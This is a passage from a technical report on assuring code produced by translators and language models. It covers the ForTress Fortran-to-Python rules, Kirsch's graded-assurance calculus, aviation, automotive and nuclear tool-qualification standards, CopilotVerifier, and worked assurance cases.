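Correcting the translator does not fix the artefacts it has already produced. The team has to run the new version on every source specification and compare the resulting contracts with the old ones. An unchanged contract needs no further work. Where a contract has changed, the team can use the verifier to find out which programs are correct, because only those can be proved against the new contract. The team can do all this only if it has kept every source specification and knows where each artefact is in use.

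Kirsch turns this into a rule for updates. If an update leaves every earlier output byte-for-byte identical, old results need no rechecking. Any other update gets a new version number, and everything that depends on the translator goes through its checks again. Repairing a fault that affected earlier outputs always requires a new version number and repeated checks.

Reviewers' mistakes in reading contracts can't be corrected by rerunning a tool, as a translator's mistakes can once it is fixed. One wrong contract may suggest a pattern to search for, but people have to reread each match.

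### ForTress: turning a model's translations into rules

The translators in earlier sections had human designers. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a translator from a model's translations, to convert scientific programs from Fortran to Python. When the model translates a construct, ForTress records the decision as a rule with a Fortran pattern, a condition for using it, and the Python to produce. A conventional program then applies the rules, so the same source always gives the same result. If no rule fits, the program stops and the model has to propose one.

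Fortran's `ANINT` function rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3, while NumPy's `round` takes halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Tests can easily miss the difference because the two functions agree on values such as 1.5 and 2.25. In one program for modelling materials, using the wrong function changed three results from −4 to 4.

Dai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 translate fifty snippets that used `ANINT` or a related function, six times each. On average, it mistranslated 34.5 of the fifty. The errors were not independent even though the model translated each snippet separately, since most snippets came out wrong. A bad compiler rule would have mistranslated every use of `ANINT`, but fixing that rule once would have corrected them all.

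Some rules are used very often. Fortran usually counts array positions from 1 and Python from 0, and ForTress recorded about 49,000 uses of the rule that subtracts 1, including some it later discarded. A mistake in that rule would break almost every program immediately. The rounding rule is more dangerous because it gives wrong results so rarely that the error is easy to miss.

#### What the audit covered

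To audit the rules, a model wrote formal definitions of parts of Fortran and Python in Lean and, for each rule, a claim that the translation preserves the result. Experts then spent about one person-week checking that the definitions matched the real languages and that each claim described the rule actually in use. Lean's kernel checked the proofs and refutations.

The audit has 188 records for 193 rules.

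| Outcome | Records |
|---|---|
| Proved under the stated assumptions | 80 |
| Proved only under extra conditions | 41 |
| Outside the formal definitions | 25 |
| Unfinished | 42 |

Thirty-one of the 121 proofs came after a counterexample had forced a repair. One of these repairs concerned integer powers. Fortran evaluates 2 to the power −1 as 0 when both numbers are integers, but the original rule produced Python code that returned 0.5. The model working without Lean kept generating the same faulty translation.

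The extra conditions matter because the rule doesn't enforce them. For example, the array section `a(1:-1)` is empty in Fortran, but the translated Python can select elements. The proof assumes that sections stay within the array, so something else has to guarantee that they do.

Of the 25 records outside the definitions, eleven need language features that the definitions lack, nine depend on settings or extensions that the user supplies, and five have test runs that show a fault. In one of those five, Fortran keeps a variable's value between calls, but the Python version resets it.

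Even the finished proofs use exact arithmetic, while the programs use floating-point numbers. Opus 5.5 also proposed translating `ANINT(x)` as `floor(x + 0.5)`. The Lean definitions would reveal the error at −2.5, where this gives −2 instead of −3, but not the error just below 0.5, where the computer rounds the sum up to 1, giving 1 instead of 0.

Dai and colleagues therefore also rely on tests. They translated 105,631 lines of Fortran from 15 scientific packages, and every tested output matched the original bit for bit, in some cases only after they fixed the starting contents of memory. Using the rules cost \$960, compared with \$1,721 to have the model translate everything directly. Fewer than half the audit records have a proof without extra conditions, so many rules could still carry a shared fault that these tests don't trigger.

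### Kirsch's calculus: grading each step

Kirsch's July 2026 paper describes an approach between proving a translator once and reading every output. It assumes that any translator may be wrong and sets out what people can still conclude. Its system, hurdy-gurdy, answers questions such as whether a C program can reach a failure line by translating the program in several steps into a form a solver can handle. AI models wrote the whole system and most of the paper's text, and no person reviewed either for correctness.

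Each step receives one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest, nothing is known about it. At the next, the same input always gives the same output. The third level means that a check has passed for this particular program, and the highest covers every program in a stated part of the language. A route is only as strong as its weakest step:

$$level(route) = \min_i\, level(step_i)$$

The route from C begins with the compiler gcc, which meets only the second level, so the whole route meets only that level, however good the later steps are.

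The check at the third level runs the source program and its translation, converts the translation's run back into the source program's terms, and compares the two runs. If they differ, the comparison shows where and in which variable. Passing the check can strengthen a weak step, but only for that program. The gcc step has no such check, so the guarantee starts from the compiled program.

Hurdy-gurdy also has two routes from RISC-V machine code to the solver. One uses a model-written translator that follows the processor's manual, and the other follows an official formal definition. If their answers disagree, at least one route is wrong, but they can also agree because both contain the same mistake. On 78 questions about ten test programs, both routes gave the expected answer every time.

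Agreement between translators is better evidence that they are correct when they were developed independently. Solidity's array fault was in both routes through its compiler because the developers had consulted the older route's code while writing parts of the newer one and, according to the Solidity team, sometimes translated it directly. Comparing the two routes would therefore not have revealed the fault. Comparing Lean kernels that share code can likewise miss faults in the shared code.

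### Why "it can happen" is easier to confirm than "it never happens"

If the solver reports that a program can fail and supplies a failing input, anyone can check the report by running the original program on that input. If the program fails, the report is true, even if the solver and every translator were faulty. This check relies only on the interpreter that runs the program and the small amount of code that recognises the failure.

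No single run can confirm that a program never fails, because that claim covers every input. The claim depends on each translation preserving every possible failure and on the solver missing none.

In one of Kirsch's examples, the question is whether two whole numbers between 2 and 65,537 can have the product 2,147,488,281. They can, and multiplying 46,341 by itself confirms it. For 2,147,483,647, which is prime, the answer is no. Confirming this took an 11.8 MB certificate and a formally verified checker, and the result still depends on the program that translated the question into logic.

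A verified contract means that no permitted input leads to a wrong result. A translator fault can make verification wrongly succeed for many artefacts without anyone noticing. False alarms do much less harm, because replaying the reported failure shows that it doesn't happen.

### What got past the checks

Kirsch lists 24 defects from the project's history. Comparisons between components caught 15, and an audit of the project's own checks found seven more. The list can't show how many defects nobody found.

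One defect reached every translator that produced the BTOR2 format because they shared a library that wrote some lines in the wrong order. The only solver then in use accepted the output, so the defect went unnoticed until the project added two more solvers, which rejected it. In another case, the RISC-V interpreter and a translator both treated multiplication as addition, so the comparison between them passed and only a manual audit found the mistake.

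The project planted faults in one translator to measure how many would escape its checks. In the first round, two faults that confused two kinds of bit shift escaped every check, because the tests had only shifted zeros. In a later round, the checks missed a fault that confused "less than" with "less than or equal", because no test compared equal numbers. After the project improved the tests, none of 55 planted faults escaped.

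Kirsch points out that this result doesn't show that the escape rate is zero, because the tests had been tuned to these kinds of fault. Even if none of 55 new, randomly chosen faults escaped, the true rate could still be about 5%.

A further experiment planted six misreadings, each in both the interpreter and the translator. Comparing the two exposed none of them. The independently derived route exposed four, and a simulator built outside the project exposed all six. The simulator had missed one in the first run because the test numbers all had the same sign.

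The checks themselves also failed. One searched a proof checker's output for the word "VERIFIED", so it accepted "NOT VERIFIED" as a success. The project found this by deliberately submitting a false proof. Lean has checked the central theorems of the calculus, but the escape figures come from model-written test code that no person has reviewed.

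## What do safety standards accept in place of checking every output?

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry used code generators long before language models existed. Their safety standards let a team either verify everything a tool produces or gather enough evidence about the tool in advance to skip some of that work.

### The aviation rule

Developers of aircraft software mostly follow the DO-178C standard, and a companion document, DO-330, covers their tools. The US aviation regulator's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017) accepts the two documents as one way to meet the agency's rules, though not the only one.

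Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if a team uses it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an informational paper from a user group for these standards, gives the example of a program that generates source code from diagrams. If engineers check the source code against the diagrams, the generator needs no qualification. If they don't, and a software failure could be catastrophic, the generator needs the highest of five tool qualification levels (TQLs).

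The level depends on what a tool error could do and on how critical the software is. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where it would have minor effects.

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the aircraft software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and the team drops other work because of the result | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
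| Checks something, and the team drops no other work | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A TQL-1 tool must meet 76 objectives. A TQL-5 tool must meet only 14, and nobody has to show how its developers built it.

Compilers usually need no qualification because developers verify their output by testing the compiled program. A typical aircraft project therefore doesn't review its compiler or rely on a proof that the compiler is correct.

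In *Dissimilar tools*, Pothon (2015) reads the standards as giving less credit for verifying a tool's output than for qualifying the tool. On this reading, a team with a qualified code generator may be able to skip some tests of the generated code, because the qualification included equivalent tests. A team that only verifies the output of an unqualified generator gets no such reduction. The Forum discussed the subject but could not agree on a position.

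### Tool confidence in cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assigns each tool one of three tool confidence levels (TCL1 to TCL3). A team first asks whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If not, the tool is at TCL1. If so, the team judges how confident it is that something else will prevent or catch the error. High confidence also gives TCL1, medium confidence gives TCL2 and low confidence gives TCL3.

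A TCL1 tool needs no qualification. For other tools, the standard lists four kinds of evidence: a record of past use, an assessment of how the developers work, validation of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard. For the most critical functions, it recommends the last two most strongly.

A team that uses a verifier such as Dafny to check a language model's output could argue that the model is at TCL1, because the verifier will catch its errors. That argument holds for the code and the proof hints, but not for an outermost contract that the model wrote. Under DO-178C, too, someone would have to verify that contract.

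### TELEPERM XS: a checked generator and a proved compiler

TELEPERM XS is a control platform that the French company Framatome sells for nuclear power plants, where it shuts reactors down in an emergency. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how a drawing is turned into software that runs on a processor. The code generator is an ordinary deterministic program. Framatome checks the generator's output on every run, then relies on a compiler that others have proved correct.

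Control engineers choose from more than 100 types of ready-made blocks, such as adders, switches and delays, and connect them with signal lines in a diagram. The generator turns the diagram into C code that mostly calls the blocks in sequence. Framatome has already compiled and qualified the blocks.

A separate validator then reads both the diagram and the C code. It checks that:

- every block, parameter, input and output in the code has an exact counterpart in the diagram, and the diagram contains no others;
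- every signal connects the same blocks in both, with the same type;
- for every signal, the code calls the block that produces it before the block that uses it.

The last check must allow for more than one valid sequence of code, because two blocks with no connection between them can run in either order. If an adder feeds a multiplier, however, the adder must run first. In a feedback loop, every block seems to have to run before every other. Each loop contains a delay block, which passes its value on in the next cycle, so the validator resolves the contradiction by splitting that block in two.

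This is translation validation as Pnueli and colleagues proposed it, with a validator that nobody has proved correct. Framatome keeps the validator independent by not letting it share any source code with the generator, because a fault in shared code could cause an error and also hide it.

CompCert compiles the C code only if the validator accepts it. Framatome avoids CompCert's unproved extensions, but some of the unproved layers that Monniaux and Boulmé listed remain. One is especially important here because the generated code stores each signal in a small C structure, and CompCert copies structures with a built-in operation that unproved code expands into assembly. Monniaux and Boulmé had found bugs in that operation on several processor families.

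Berard and Kreckel have moved most of the expansion into a proved step in a fork of CompCert, leaving only a simple translation of each small copy unproved. They also merged neighbouring copies and had the generator sort its variables to allow more merging. On 82 processors in a real plant design, the functions that route input signals ran 1.9 times faster on average. Framatome has not yet put these changes into the product.

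After compilation, an ordinary linker assembles the final program. Another nuclear project that uses CompCert checks this step with Valex, which compares the finished binary with CompCert's output. Framatome still tests the whole control system, and Berard and Kreckel don't expect formal verification to make those tests unnecessary. They see two other benefits in a trustworthy toolchain. Engineers often simulate or analyse the diagrams instead of the code, and with such a toolchain their results apply to the code as well. Small changes to a diagram also become easier to justify later.

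Nuclear regulators have not accepted reviewing a tool as a substitute for checking its output. Berard and Kreckel describe a broad consensus that each stage of such a toolchain needs both thorough verification of its output by diverse methods and evidence that it preserves the meaning of its input.

### CopilotVerifier: a proof for each generated program

NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors, small programs that watch a vehicle during flight and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. Copilot's compiler turns each monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes CopilotVerifier, a tool built by the company Galois with NASA, which proves for each monitor that the C code behaves the same way as the original Copilot code.

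The running example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings, turns the heating on below 18 °C and signals for it to go off above 21 °C. In Copilot, the temperatures form an endless stream $s$. The C program keeps only five of them, in an array $buf$ that it reuses in a circle, with $idx$ marking the oldest. After $n$ steps, the two programs correspond if

$$s(n+i) = buf[(idx+i) \bmod 5] \quad \text{for } 0 \leq i < 5$$

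CopilotVerifier proves that the programs correspond at the start, and that if they correspond before a step, they correspond after it. It also proves that in each step both programs call the same alarm functions with the same values. By induction, they behave identically for any number of steps. The thermostat needs five small proofs for the starting state and 44 for the step, of which 30 show that the C code accesses its array only within bounds. An SMT solver does all the proofs.

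While building the tool, the developers found and reported eight bugs in Copilot. Some made the C code read or write outside its memory, and some produced C code that was clearly wrong. Others made Copilot and the generated C give different results. For example, the sign function returned 0 for zero in Copilot but 1 in C. The developers doubt that random testing would have caught some of the memory errors, one of which had remained in Copilot until 2022.

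NASA's Langley Research Center used the tool on monitors that flew on drones and warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team justified the flights with the proofs and with randomised tests of memory use, running time and crashes.

Proving the compiler correct would have covered all future monitors at once, but the developers decided against it because it was too expensive. CompCert and CakeML had each taken several people several years, and this was an industrial project with a fixed budget and a compiler that NASA was already using. Adapting Vélus, a verified compiler for a similar language, would also have taken considerable work. CopilotVerifier took just under a year to build and has 1,854 lines of code, though it depends on much larger existing libraries.

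Keeping the effort low left CopilotVerifier with limitations. It normally treats floating-point operations as unknown functions, so it proves only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order. If Clang, the C compiler it uses, computes a division at compile time, the tool may reject correct code. It also checks code compiled without optimisation, so a team that deploys an optimised version is trusting Clang's optimiser.

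A third gap is that CopilotVerifier can reject a program over a valid array index, and the workaround adds a trusted assumption that needs review. One small monitor picks an element from a two-element array, using an index that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but CopilotVerifier can't prove this, so it rejects the program. The user can get it accepted by stating that the index is less than 2, which the tool then assumes without proof.

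### Denney and Fischer's inferred annotations

The closest precedent for checking model-written programs one at a time also comes from NASA. In the early 2000s, Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer worked with two code generators at its Ames Research Center, AutoBayes for statistical programs and AutoFilter for navigation software. They considered realistic generators too complex to verify directly, so they set out to certify each generated program.

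They first extended the generators to write annotations, including loop invariants, along with the code. A theorem prover could then show automatically that a program obeyed a chosen safety property, such as never using a variable before giving it a value. But this approach required access to the generator's source, and the extensions were hard to maintain because the code for writing annotations was scattered throughout the generator.

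In *A Generic Annotation Inference Algorithm for the Safety Certification of Automatically Generated Code* (2006), Denney and Fischer inferred the annotations from the finished program without changing the generator. This is possible because generated code is repetitive. For example, a generator may fill every matrix with one of a few standard loops, so the algorithm can recognise each loop by matching it to a pattern. The algorithm finds each place where the program uses a variable, follows every path back to where the variable gets its value, and adds annotations along the way.

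Suppose a program fills an array in one loop and reads it in another. The annotation algorithm matches the first loop to a pattern and adds the invariant that all elements up to the current position have values. It carries that fact forward to the second loop, where the prover needs it. The annotations are proof hints, so a person has to trust only the safety property, the rules that generate the proof obligations and the prover.

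A model could both write the program and propose the annotations. Denney and Fischer's patterns would not transfer well, because they depend on how one generator writes code, and a model's code is much more varied. Their division of trust would still apply, but so would its main weakness, since a navigation program can initialise every variable and still compute the wrong position.

Copilot's developers have also tried having the compiler write contracts. For each C function, the compiler wrote a contract based on the monitor into the comments, and a tool called Frama-C proved that the code met it. People sometimes had to edit the contracts before the proofs would succeed, and any such edit needs its own review.

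### Why a model cannot inherit a generator's qualification

DO-178C defines qualification for a specific airborne system, so even a conventional generator's qualification doesn't automatically carry over to the next aircraft. Within one project, though, the qualification covers outputs that nobody has looked at. According to Pothon, this is possible because the generator's requirements give the exact code it must produce for each element of a diagram, and its developers test it on a representative set of input files. One file can stand for many others because the generator applies the same rules to all of them.

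A language model has no such list of rules. It may also return different code for the same request, so a successful test doesn't show what the next run will produce. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the standard, restricted qualification to deterministic tools.

Fixing the model's weights and removing the randomness from its output would make it repeatable, but that would not be enough. A small change in the wording of a request could still change the code in a way that no requirement predicts, so a test on one request is weak evidence about similar ones. A new version of the model would also count as a changed tool. For tools that qualified under the older rules, the FAA asks for an analysis of the effect of any such change, and it is hard to see how anyone would do that for a model's weights.

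In Pothon's analysis, a code generator can remain unqualified at every software level if a TQL-5 checker verifies its output. A model used as the generator therefore doesn't need to be qualified, and variation in its output affects only how many attempts it needs to pass the checker.

The credit covers only what the checker examines. DO-178C also requires developers to verify that source code follows a coding standard, contains no undocumented functions, and stays within its limits on time and stack memory. A proof that code meets its contract usually covers none of these requirements. GPT-6 Astra's first verified compressor for Djinnlang met its specification but ran out of stack memory.

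If a team wants to drop tests because the proofs succeeded, the checker must meet a stricter tool qualification level. For software at levels A and B, that level is TQL-4, which requires evidence about how the checker's developers built it. Pothon notes that this evidence can be hard to get for an off-the-shelf tool, which would probably be a problem for Dafny and Z3.

The checker must also be independent of the tool it checks. DO-330 suggests separate development teams or a different technical approach. Pothon adds that the two tools can't share libraries, and that even writing them in the same language may count against their independence. A program and checker written by the same model would be hard to defend as independent, given that Kirsch's comparison missed all six misreadings planted in both components it compared.

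Using a second model as the checker doesn't help either, unless that model can be qualified. Pothon expresses the general rule as $n \times 0 = 0$, meaning that any number of unqualified tools earns no credit. In practice, authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified tools for simple, mechanical checks, but judging whether a contract is right is neither simple nor mechanical.

#### Regulators and generative tools

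In a September 2026 conference paper on its approach to AI in aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applied the same rule to AI-based tools. It wrote that these tools may not need qualification if their outputs are "fully and independently verified", but that if a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention code generation, but the principle applies to it.

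More detailed rules are still being developed. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that EASA's proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI for a later extension. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides on safety-critical software, lists a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, and an aviation standard for AI, ED-324, due at the end of 2026. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025), a notice that expired in March 2026, applied only to the agency's staff and contractors, not to companies seeking approval for an aircraft.

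### Two assurance cases for one component

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. CopilotVerifier's developers sketch one for the thermostat as a diagram. Smaller claims support the top claim, and each smaller claim is supported by a proof with a plain description of what it shows. The developers are still working out how to make such evidence convincing to auditors.

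Suppose a model writes `Largest` for a machine that sounds an alarm when its highest recent temperature reading exceeds a limit. The claim is that `Largest` returns the highest reading every time the alarm program calls it. In the first case, a person writes the five-line Djinnlang specification, and a reviewed translator produces the contract and the obligations.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat the case if false |
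|---|---|---|
| The specification describes what the alarm needs | A person has compared the five lines with the alarm's requirements | The alarm needs the highest reading and not, say, the largest deviation from a target |
| The translator turns the specification into the right contract | Reviewers have read the translator's specification, and a proof shows that the translator meets it | The review missed no fault that affects these five lines, and the team is using the version that people reviewed |
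| The model has not changed what it had to prove | The translator has regenerated the obligations and compared them word for word | The comparison and the search for unproved assumptions have no loophole |

In the second case, the model drafts the Dafny contract, and a person reviews it before the model writes the code.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat the case if false |
|---|---|---|
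| The contract describes what the alarm needs | A person has read the contract and every definition it uses, and has tried it on examples such as 9 for the list 3, 8, 5 | The reader noticed every missing or unwanted condition |
| The contract is the one the person approved | The team locked the text after the review, and a script compares it with the final version | The lock covers the definitions as well as the contract |
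| The proof adds no unproved facts | A script has searched for assumptions, axioms and external code | The script recognises every way of introducing them |

Three further claims belong in both cases:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat the case if false |
|---|---|---|
| The code meets the contract | Dafny has proved every obligation | This proof doesn't depend on a fault in Dafny or Z3 |
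| The running program behaves like the verified one | Engineers have tested the compiled program | The tests exercise anything that the compiler gets wrong |
| The alarm program never passes an empty list | A proof of the alarm program, or a check while it runs | The check is present in every place that calls `Largest` |

The last of these is easy to forget because the proof of `Largest` succeeds without it. If the temperature sensor fails and the list is empty, the precondition is false and the proof guarantees nothing, even though the alarm may well matter then.

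For the next component, a team using a translator can reuse the second row of the first table and needs a person only for the new specification. However, a fault found later in the translator puts every case that relies on that row in doubt. With reviewed contracts, the cases are formally separate but can depend on the same reader. If a reader turns out to have approved a contract without `r in a`, an auditor has good reason to recheck that reader's other approvals.

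Neither case supports the claim that `Largest` finishes in time for the alarm to be useful. That claim needs separate evidence, such as measurements on the actual processor.

DO-178C would also treat the cases differently. In the second case, a person has verified the contract, so the model doesn't need qualification for drafting it. In the first, nobody reads the translator's output, so the translator needs qualification, at a level that is open to argument. A regulator might treat the translator and Dafny together as one checking tool, which would require TQL-5, or TQL-4 for the most critical software if the team drops tests. But DO-178C counts requirements as an output where a tool can insert an error. If the regulator regards the contract as a requirement, the translator needs TQL-1 at software level A and must meet 76 objectives instead of 14.

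According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, above TQL-5 the tools used to build the translator also need qualification if nobody verifies their output. A model wrote the implementation of `djinnc`, so on an aircraft project the team would have to show that something had verified that code. Dafny's proof that `djinnc` meets its specification is the obvious candidate, but the team would then also have to justify trusting Dafny for that purpose.
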